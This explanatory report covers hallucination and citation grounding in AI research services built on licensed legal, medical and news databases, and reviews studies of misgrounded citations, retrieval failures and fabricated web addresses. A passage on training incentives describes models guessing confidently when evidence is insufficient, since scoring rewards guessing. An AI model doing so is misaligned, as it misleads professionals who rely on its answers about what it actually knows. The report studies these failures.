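# Hallucination and source attribution in AI services built on licensed professional and news databases

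## What are these services, and what counts as a hallucination in them?

For decades, lawyers, doctors and business analysts have paid to search edited collections of documents, such as court decisions and statutes, clinical reference articles, and newspaper archives. Since 2023, several publishers of these collections have added AI services to them. A user types a question in ordinary language, and the service searches the collection and writes an answer with links to its sources.

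Publishers sell these services largely on reliability, an area where general chatbots have a poor record. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and many similar incidents have followed. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, reported the first systematic test of commercial legal research services. The services made errors less often than a general chatbot, but some of their errors were harder to notice because the cited case existed but did not support the sentence attached to it.

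Most of the evidence on these failures comes from law. Researchers have tested clinical services less, and independent tests of licensed news archives are scarce. In all of these fields, the first difficulty in finding out how often the services fail is that vendors, computer scientists and legal scholars have used "hallucination" to mean quite different things.

### The model and the database

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. In Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), a guide for judges, the company's legal technology expert Pablo Arredondo points out that the same process produces both good answers and hallucinations, and that it takes a person to tell them apart.

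A licensed database is a collection of professional or news documents that a publisher owns or has rights to use. Publishers usually edit, index and update these collections, and the indexing can matter as much as the documents.

The best-known example is Lexis+ AI, a legal research service that LexisNexis put on sale in the United States in October 2023. According to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*, the service took that longer name in February 2026 and works from the company's case law, statutes, regulations, legal commentary and practice notes. It also checks citations against Shepard's, a citator, which is an edited index showing whether later courts have followed, criticised or overruled a case. According to LawNext's *LexisNexis Launches Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026), the company presents it as a new platform with more than 300 ready-made workflows, not just a new name. The service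 can also draw on web pages, news and a law firm's own files, and one of its modes gives the user general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An answer from Lexis in 2026 therefore need not rest on the licensed database alone. The main rival is Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, which has its own citator, KeyCite. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research came out in November 2023.

In medicine, the publisher Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. UpToDate has physician editors on staff and more than 7,600 contributors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the future of clinical knowledge*. The AI version draws only on UpToDate's content, according to the company's *UpToDate Expert AI*. Its answers link to UpToDate's articles and list their assumptions, for example that the patient is not pregnant, so that a doctor can correct any that are wrong.

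Factiva, the news archive of Dow Jones, launched its Smart Summary feature in November 2024. Dow Jones (2024) called the summaries "fully transparent and traceable". They draw only on publications that have licensed their articles for this use. There were more than 8,000 such publications by January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dow Jones Factiva passes 8,000 AI-licensed sources as demand surges* (2026).

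### Search, then writing

These services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first searches the database, and a language model then writes an answer from the documents found.

Rutgers University Libraries' *Generative AI Features in Major Databases & Platforms* describes for students how Factiva, one of these services, summarizes articles. Factiva ranks the articles that match a query by relevance, recency, quality and source credibility. It takes up to five of the top-ranked articles for the short summary and up to twenty for a longer analysis. Google's Gemini model then writes the summary from those articles, and the user can open a list of linked sources beneath it.

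Magesh and colleagues compare RAG to an open-book exam. Suppose someone asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. A model working alone, as in a closed-book exam, answers from what it learned in training. That is probably good enough for such a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may give a year that only looks plausible. With RAG, the software looks up the case and gives the model the record along with the question, so the model only has to find the date in it.

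These services can still give wrong answers, because the search may fetch the wrong documents or the model may misread the right ones. Nothing in the writing step guarantees that a sentence matches the document linked beside it.

### Is the answer correct, and do its citations support it?

Magesh and colleagues assess whether an answer is correct and whether its citations support it. Earlier research on legal hallucination mostly measured whether answers were true. That is not enough for a service that cites its sources, because a true answer can have a citation that doesn't support it.

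They illustrate the possible outcomes with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, as the Supreme Court decided in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) is also a real decision, but it concerns the warnings that police must give a suspect before questioning.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
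| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | No |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Yes |
| Yes, citing nothing | Correct | Ungrounded | No, but incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not assessed | Yes |
| "I cannot answer that" | Refusal | Not assessed | No, but incomplete |

Under this scheme, an answer is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it contains a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. An answer that cites a fabricated source, one that does not exist, is therefore a hallucination. An ungrounded answer is not, because it contains no false claim and only omits the authority a lawyer would need.

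Under the scoring rules, a single factual error makes the whole answer incorrect, but a true answer that covers only part of the question still counts as correct. A service that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so readers also need to see the rate of incomplete answers.

### What the vendors meant by "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI with a promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The announcement described hallucinations as "invented content". The promise applied to the links, though many readers will have thought it applied to the answers.

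LexisNexis said as much when pressed. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen wrote for the company that the promise was "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucination, and told users to check any citation without a link. After the first results of the Stanford test came out, LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that a link means the user can open the source and read it, while a missing link means the company could not validate the citation against its own data.

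Read that way, the claim seems to have been true. Magesh and colleagues concede that the service links to real documents. They object that this establishes very little, because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be hallucination-free in this sense. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion.

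Thomson Reuters also had no settled definition of "hallucination". Magesh and colleagues found that one executive apparently used the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined it as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), the head of product management at Westlaw, wanted to replace the word with "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. He wrote that customers would worry at least as much about real statements from real cases that are wrong for the question.

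Vendors have since changed their language. LexisNexis (2025) described ways its service "reduces" the risk of hallucination, while still describing the citations as real and linked. The 2026 Thomson Reuters guide for judges lists real cases cited for erroneous propositions as examples of hallucination, and calls them "equally troubling" in comparison with invented cases. These examples are close to what Magesh and colleagues would call misgrounded.

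Researchers also disagree about how much a misgrounded citation matters. Dahn rates the risk of harm as low when the answer itself is right, because a researcher who reads the cited case will see the problem. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than outright invention, because a user has to open the source, read it, judge its authority and compare it with the answer to notice them. Both views treat checking the source as the remedy, but they differ over how many busy people will do it.

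### Faithful to the documents, or true to the law

Computer scientists approach the word differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation and summarisation, where it meant output that the source text did not support, even if that output was true.

In their example, a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then the question of where Holmes lives. It generates the reply that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

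Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination rests on three choices, usually unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A hallucination is then any claim in the output that is false by the chosen standard. For a summary, the standard is the document being summarized. For a RAG service, they take it to be the whole collection plus general knowledge, and the retrieved documents override the model's memory.

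The older standard, faithfulness to a given text, is still widely used. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, includes one that gives the model a document, instructs it to use nothing else, and scores whether its response is consistent with that document. This is what "grounded" usually means in computer science. Magesh and colleagues explicitly use the word differently, calling an answer grounded only if it rests on the law that governs the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, the answer is misgrounded by their definition, even though it is grounded in the computer science sense.

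One of their test questions shows how much the verdicts can differ. They asked Lexis+ AI what standard applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. The service answered with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. But the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the right answer was rational basis review, a much more lenient test.

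The citation meets the vendor's standard because the link opens a genuine case. The answer is probably also faithful to the retrieved text, because it relied on the description of *Casey* in *Reynolds*. But it misstates the law, so Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

The verdicts would be reversed if the model had received the same outdated passage, ignored it, and stated the current test from memory without a citation. That answer would be unfaithful to its documents, but under the Stanford scheme it would be correct and merely incomplete.

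Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose an even stricter legal standard, under which a source justifies a legal claim only if it exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. They imagine a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The federal appellate rules allow 60 days when a federal agency is a party, but an answer could accurately cite the preceding provision, which sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. A checker who asked only whether the source was real and on topic would pass that answer.

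### What a hallucination rate measures

Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The figure means little unless the report defines hallucination, and even then it can depend heavily on how the tester applied the definition.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much a measured hallucination rate can depend on the index used to check citations. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law, without giving them a database, and extracted the statutes they cited. He counted a citation as a hallucination if it was missing from an index that software had built from real court decisions. With an early version of the index, which held about 467,000 citation records, the models appeared to hallucinate 15% to 21% of their citations. Ten weeks later the index had grown to about 331 million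 records, and the rate for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%.

The low figures were much more accurate. All 54 citations that the small index had flagged named real statute articles. The ranking of the four models also changed, though the differences between them were always too small to tell them apart with confidence. Of the four citations that the large index flagged, two named articles that could not exist, one was real, and the fourth might have been either invented or a repealed provision.

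Ovcharov's first range is similar to the Stanford result, in which the legal services hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The similarity is coincidental, though he notes that it looks like confirmation. His figure is a share of citations, while the Stanford figure is a share of answers. If one of an answer's ten citations is bad, the rate is 10% by his count and 100% by Stanford's. The two studies also counted different kinds of error. Ovcharov describes the Stanford range as a rate of fabricated citations, but it covers false and misgrounded statements of every sort. If a specialist in this problem can make that mistake, a buyer reading a brochure is likely to make it too.

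The narrow definition has also become easier to satisfy. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, counts a citation as hallucinated only if the cited law or section does not exist. The best models almost never make this error, even when answering from memory, but the rate among one family of small Thai models ranges from 2% to almost 24%. These results may not hold for American case law, which has vastly more documents for a model to recall. Still, if the best models can almost always cite real sources without a database, a promise that every citation is real means less now than it did in 2023.

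Vendors' accuracy figures need the same care. In response to the Stanford test, Thomson Reuters said its own trials had found Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to be about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had included types of questions its customers rarely ask. It did not explain how its graders treated a correct answer that cited the wrong case. Under the Stanford scheme, that answer is a hallucination, but a grader who looked only at the conclusion would mark it correct.

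## How does a wrong answer arise when the documents are right?

A service can give a wrong answer even when its database holds the current text of every relevant law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a German tenancy dispute among its test questions. A tenant receives notice to leave on February 10, 2025, and objects by email ten days later. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it was not a letter signed by hand. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right. Since January 1, 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has required only "text form", which includes email, so the objection is valid.

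To get that answer from the database, software has to split and index the code, record when each version applied, identify the question's subject, find section 574b, rank it above similar provisions and pass it to a language model. The model then has to apply the section. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong answer with a genuine source beside it.

### Splitting the documents

Most search software of this kind cuts documents into short passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

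Cutting up a legal text can separate a rule from the words that give it meaning. Section 574b requires text form, but section 126b defines it. A model that receives only section 574b has to rely on its training, or guess, to conclude that an email is enough. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), de Martim, of Brazil's Federal Senate, gives an example from Brazil's constitution. One item of Article 150 is just a phrase naming religious entities, temples and their charitable organizations. The rule that governments may not tax them comes from the article's opening words and an item in between. On its own the phrase has no legal effect, and a model could attach almost any rule to it. *StrucChunk* (2026) proposes cutting only at clause boundaries and adding each clause's place in the document to the top of the passage.

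Splitting also makes it harder to tell which document a passage came from. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, tested this on 362 nondisclosure agreements, which tend to be almost identical apart from names, dates and a few terms. More than 95% of the passages returned by a standard search came from the wrong agreement. One question was whether Evelozcity's agreement let the other side independently develop something similar to the company's confidential information. The search returned the title of a different company's agreement.

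Reuter and colleagues then had a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters, and put the summary at the start of every passage from that document. Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, this roughly halved the share of passages retrieved from the wrong document. More detailed summaries, designed with legal experts, did no better. For the Evelozcity question, the detailed summaries led the search to the right agreement, but to its introductory boilerplate. Near-identical contracts are an unusually hard case, and a publisher's index could restrict the search to the named document. Still, a 500-character passage contains very little that identifies the document it came from.

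### Recording dates and status

A rule is in force because of an event, such as a vote in parliament or a court ruling. As de Martim points out, software cannot tell from a rule's wording whether such an event has happened, so someone has to record it. The record needs more than one date, because a law can enter into force on one day and start to apply on another. It also has to cover rulings that change what a provision means without changing its text.

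Old versions of a law matter too. In another question from Prior and colleagues, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time. Since August 24, 2017, the police have been able to order such samples themselves. A service that searched only the current code would find a real provision, valid today, and wrongly call the order lawful.

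Reconstructing old versions of a statute is tedious because an amending law typically gives only the new wording. Language models cannot yet reliably replace editors in this work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models got the merged text exactly right half of the time for a single amendment and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments.

Models also have trouble working out a case's status from court opinions. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), they could apply simple logic, such as the rule that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one. But they made mistakes about timing on more complex, open-ended questions and did worse on older cases.

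### Why similar text may not apply

Search can also fail by retrieving documents on the wrong topic. Magesh and colleagues put a bar exam question to Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters service that draws on articles by the company's own lawyers. The question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but the service retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, which shares the question's vocabulary. Lexis+ AI made a similar error with the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name.

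Textual similarity is a poor guide to whether a document applies. That depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and whether some special condition holds, and a short passage may mention none of these. The old and new versions of section 574b cover the same subject but differ in the form they require. The old version may even look closer to the tenant's question, because the question mentions a letter signed by hand.

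Many systems use a second model to rerank the search results, which can add its own bias. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fang and colleagues attached invented publication dates to passages without changing their content. The rerankers systematically ranked passages higher when they had later dates. That preference would help with the 2025 tenancy question but hurt with the 2017 blood sample.

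Prior and colleagues instead filter the law by date before searching it. Their software takes the date from the question and discards every version of the law that was not in force on that date. When they removed the filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

### Three answers built on real cases

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues collected answers from Lexis+ AI that show how these failures combine.

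When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, the service offered *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision of a federal court in Virginia. The search probably matched the word "Luther", which here was the name of a party. The answer presented the case as Wilgarten's opinion but also mentioned an appeal against "Judge Ellis's decision", which suggests that Ellis wrote it. Judge Brinkema wrote it, and Ellis had made an earlier ruling in the dispute. The opinion was also not notable, since it was unpublished and only one later document outside the case's own history had cited it. The right response was that the database contained no such judge, but the search returned this case and the model based its answer on it.

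The answer about abortion regulations went wrong in another way. No court had overturned its source, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, so a citator check on that case would have found no problem. The obsolete law was in the passage of *Reynolds* that describes the overruled *Casey* decision. To prevent this error, software would have to identify every case that a retrieved passage relies on and check the status of each.

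In the third example, Lexis+ AI wrote that section 67.2300 of a Missouri law made unauthorized sleeping and camping on state-owned land a class C misdemeanor. It cited *Byrd v. State*, the 2023 case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. The court had to describe the law before ruling on it, and the answer repeated the description without the ruling.

The error may arise between search and writing, if the software gave the model only the passage that best matched the question and that passage left out the ruling. The model may also have received the ruling and failed to use it. An outside tester cannot tell which happened, because users can see which documents the service retrieved but not which parts it gave to the model.

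With that limitation, Magesh and colleagues estimated what contributed to each hallucination by comparing the answers with the retrieved documents. The columns add up to more than 100% because one hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
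| Source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

*StrucChunk* attributes 40–50% of the errors in these services to retrieval failures. That fits Lexis+ AI but not Westlaw, which often found helpful documents and then misdescribed them. The underlying models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the share caused by retrieval may have changed.

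### Misreading the text, or overriding it

Some of Westlaw's reasoning errors were elementary. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a bank's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan does not count as the return of part of the money. Westlaw's answer cited the case for the opposite. Another answer stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. Judicial opinions often describe someone else's position, and a model that attributes that position to the court will misstate the law.

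Ask Practical Law AI's answer on abortion is harder to explain. It too gave the "undue burden" test as current law, even though the service had found suitable, current documents. The three articles it cited all discuss the reversal of *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that such answers may arise when a model has seen far more text about a well-known rule during training than about an exception to it, and follows its training over the few passages it receives with the question. The undue burden test was the law for three decades, so a model trained on legal writing will have seen it described as current law many times.

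*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong such defaults can be. In 2021 China replaced several statutes with a single Civil Code, but courts still apply the old statutes to many events that predate it. The researchers drew on 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, asked which provisions applied, and compared the replies with the provisions the court had cited. All nine models scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when the old law did. In most errors, the model applied the new code to an old-law case.

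A lack of legal knowledge does not fully explain the models' errors. When shown a provision, they correctly identified it as old or new 88% to 100% of the time, and they scored above 80% on abstract questions about which law applies when. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 2% to 24%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1% and 3% at every setting. A short hint about the timing rules helped some models more, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 13% to about 50%.

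These models had no retrieved documents, so the experiment measures the default that a retrieved text would have to overcome, not how often it would overcome it. Prior and colleagues come closer to measuring the latter. With the date filter on, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the correct version of the law without fault in 68% to 73% of their single-provision questions about older law, and ChatGPT-5.2 did so in 48% to 56%. The filter had removed the wrong versions, so in the remaining cases either the search missed the right provision or the model did not apply it properly.

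### Outdated medicine and corrected news

The same failures can occur outside law, but documented cases from licensed clinical and news services are hard to find. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of a health rule that changed. The United States has required food labels to declare nine allergens since sesame was added to the list in 2023. An older page that gives eight would match a question about how many allergens must be declared just as well.

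Prior and colleagues cite tests in which Vladika and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4o, medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as new evidence emerged. The models did much worse when they had to give the latest answer, and often gave the outdated one. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of older literature in the training data. A clinical service that searches an up-to-date reference work should avoid most of these errors if the model follows the text.

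A search can also miss a correction or retraction that the archive stores separately from the original document. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has lost a lawsuit, then publishes a two-line correction the next day saying that the company had won. A search for the lawsuit may rank the original story first, since it has far more matching text. In the same way, a search could miss the notice retracting a medical paper. The archive can prevent this by replacing the original text or by linking the two records so that the software always retrieves both.

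### False premises and guessing

The Wilgarten question contained a false premise, a well-known way to mislead a language model. Magesh and colleagues included 22 such questions, one of which asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. But the services were more accurate on these questions than on ordinary legal research. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI correctly answered that only intentional action can, and cited cases. Ask Practical Law AI refused most of the false-premise questions, but it accepted a false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position in the same-sex marriage decision, which she had joined, and added more false information about the case.

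More generally, models answer when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model has to learn each one individually. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The same probably applies to questions about who wrote an obscure court opinion and when.

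Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

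They propose that each test state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

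The argument also applies to retrieval. If a search finds nothing conclusive and answers are scored only as right or wrong, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how many of a service's errors come from this incentive, but the German tests contain a suggestive result. Prior and colleagues told models to reply with a set phrase if they had too little information. They then asked 115 questions about laws that had changed after the models' training, without supplying any documents. ChatGPT-5.1 never used the phrase, although it reached the right outcome only 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

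### When is there enough text to answer?

Relevant documents may not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from it. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same research, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" web page error its name. A passage explaining what the error means is relevant, but it is insufficient unless it also names CERN, the European physics laboratory.

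Joren and colleagues had a Gemini model label whether retrieved texts were sufficient to answer a question, and its labels matched those of human experts on 93% of 115 examples. In their tests, models from 2024 gave some wrong answers even when the text was sufficient, so better search alone would not have solved the problem. Adding documents also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without them and 19% with them. Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered wrongly 10% of the time with no documents and 66% of the time with insufficient ones. A service that retrieves loosely related material may therefore give more wrong answers than one that retrieves nothing.

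When the text was insufficient, the models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by lucky guesses. A rule to abstain on all such questions would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered by 2–10%.

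The strict rule looks more attractive for a legal or medical service than it did in their tests, which used general knowledge questions. A citation cannot support an answer that the cited text does not contain, even if the answer is true.

A sufficiency check also helps with missing information but not with outdated information, which matters a good deal in law. It tests whether the text offers an answer, and the definition deliberately allows that answer to be false. The description of *Casey* in *Reynolds* would pass easily because it states a clear, though outdated, test for abortion regulations.

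### Searching more than once

Newer systems can plan several searches, check the results and search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes Google's version. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and any allergic reactions during a hospital stay. One component divides the request into simpler searches. The first round finds the medications and the diet but nothing about allergies. Another component compares a draft answer and the retrieved passages with the request, identifies what is missing, and triggers a new search on terms such as "rashes". The system writes its final answer only when this check finds nothing missing.

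This helps most when one fact is needed to find another. One test question asks which of the two most-watched American television finales was longer, and by how much. The system must identify the shows as *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* before it can look up the length of each finale. Google tested the system on 824 such questions with a collection of 2,676 documents, and reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. When Google added three unrelated collections as a distraction, the system still answered 90.1% of the questions correctly.

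That is a large improvement in finding scattered facts, but the accuracy figure does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. In the television example, the simpler system reported that it had found no running times, which was unhelpful but true. A system built to keep searching will give fewer such replies, and users need to know how many of the extra answers are wrong. Errors can also start in more places. If the first search had identified the wrong show, the second could have found that show's exact running time and made the wrong answer look well researched.

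Prior and colleagues tested self-directed search on law that changes over time. The models could choose whether to search the web and what to search for, except DeepSeek V3.2, which received search results automatically. The table shows how often each model reached the right outcome. Where it gives a range, the range covers two methods of searching the date-filtered statutes.

| Model | Law that governs | From memory | With web search | With date-filtered statutes |
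|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changed after training | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so these figures include lucky guesses. With web search, ChatGPT-5.1's legal reasoning was fully correct on 3% of questions, compared with 46% to 50% when it had the date-filtered statutes.

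The comparison reflects differences in the source as well as the search strategy, because the open web is messier than a dated collection of statutes. A self-directed search inside a licensed database might do much better. But web search did introduce an error of its own. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on a 0-to-1 scale on questions about older law when the events were relatively recent. When the models answered from memory or used the date filter, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues think web search favors recent content, so it returns the current version of a law even when the question is about an earlier one.

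## How is a source attached to a claim, and what does the citation prove?

After a service finds the right documents, it still has to show which of them supports each sentence of its answer. How the software attaches a link to a sentence determines what the link proves, though readers often take the link itself as proof.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the example of a question about the capital of Germany. Suppose the search returns one document that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the nightlife document, the source exists and is loosely relevant, but it does not support the claim. If the model cites the other document, the source supports the claim, but the model may have known the answer from its training and then picked a document that agreed. The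 reader cannot tell from the answer and the link whether the model relied on the document.

A citation therefore raises four questions: whether the source exists, whether it is relevant, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model actually used it. A publisher can answer the first with certainty because it holds the documents, but the other three are harder to answer.

### Ways of attaching a source

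The simplest method is to number the retrieved passages and instruct the model to cite those numbers as it writes its answer. *C²-Cite* describes this as efficient, because the model needs only one pass, but dependent on how well the model follows the required format. Software can reject any number that matches no passage, which ensures that the cited source exists, but whether the source supports the sentence still depends on the model.

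Alternatively, the model can write the whole answer first, and software can look for a passage that matches each sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an early version of ChatGPT. The model answered from memory, and software attached the most similar of 100 retrieved passages to each statement. The passages fully supported 26.7% of the statements. When ChatGPT instead received five passages and cited them as it wrote, the figure was 73.6%. The answers from memory were nearly as accurate, but their wording often resembled none of the passages, so the software had trouble finding a match.

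Citing afterwards can work much better than that. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of citing while writing with four methods of citing afterwards, nearly all using the same small Llama model. On Gao and colleagues' test, the most advanced method of citing afterwards included 75% of the expected sources, against 37% for the most advanced method of citing while writing. The method that reached 75% searches repeatedly and verifies its citations, whereas Gao and colleagues made a single match by similarity.

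A passage may resemble a sentence without supporting it, and even a dedicated checker can miss the difference. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found that models often accepted a citation to the wrong page of the right case because the page covered a related topic.

A service can also show the reader an exact quotation. Either the model copies a passage and software checks it against the source, or the model marks the passage and software copies it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven of fourteen models attached a genuine quotation to at least 90% of their claims. Smaller models had more trouble, and only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the check, even with allowance for differences in formatting. A common problem was that a genuine quotation was too short to support the whole sentence.

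Legal services may also add a citator flag, which describes the case's later treatment, not whether the case supports the sentence. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn about answers that present a dissenting judge's opinion as binding law. A flag on the case as a whole would not reveal that error.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes markers as it composes | The marker refers to a retrieved document, if software checks the number | Whether the document supports the claim and whether the model used it |
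| Software matches finished sentences to documents | The document exists and resembles the sentence | Whether it supports the claim; the match cannot show where the claim came from |
| Exact quotation | The quoted words appear in the source | Whether they support the whole claim |
| Link check | The document exists | Relevance, support and use |
| Citator flag | The reader sees the recorded treatment of the case | Whether the case supports the claim |

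### Fabricated web addresses

Links are easy to check in a fixed collection, because the software can look up every document. On the open web, a model can write an address that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used software to try to open about 221,000 addresses that AI systems had cited. If an address did not load, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed, and they counted addresses without one as fabricated.

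By this measure, 3% to 13% of addresses were fabricated, depending on the system. That range comes from ten systems that answered 100 research questions, not from all 221,000 addresses, and the counts listed for those systems add up to only about 23,000. In the larger set of 168,021 addresses from three models, 8.2% did not load, but that includes real pages that have since disappeared. Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates conservative, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as fabricated once it went offline.

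Every dead address cited by four OpenAI models with web search was fabricated, which suggests that these models sometimes composed addresses instead of copying them from search results. OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, cited far more pages, but 65% of its dead addresses had once been real. Rao and colleagues suggest that this agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this from outside. Google's agent had the highest fabrication rate, at 13.3%. All ten systems are now at least a year old.

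When three models could check their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The software could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visits. An outside tester would face the same obstacle with a subscription database, but the database's publisher would not.

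Rao and colleagues point out that a system that retrieves from a known collection can avoid inventing web addresses by taking its links from that collection. Several professional services now also search the web, and this safeguard does not cover that part of an answer.

### Citation recall and citation precision

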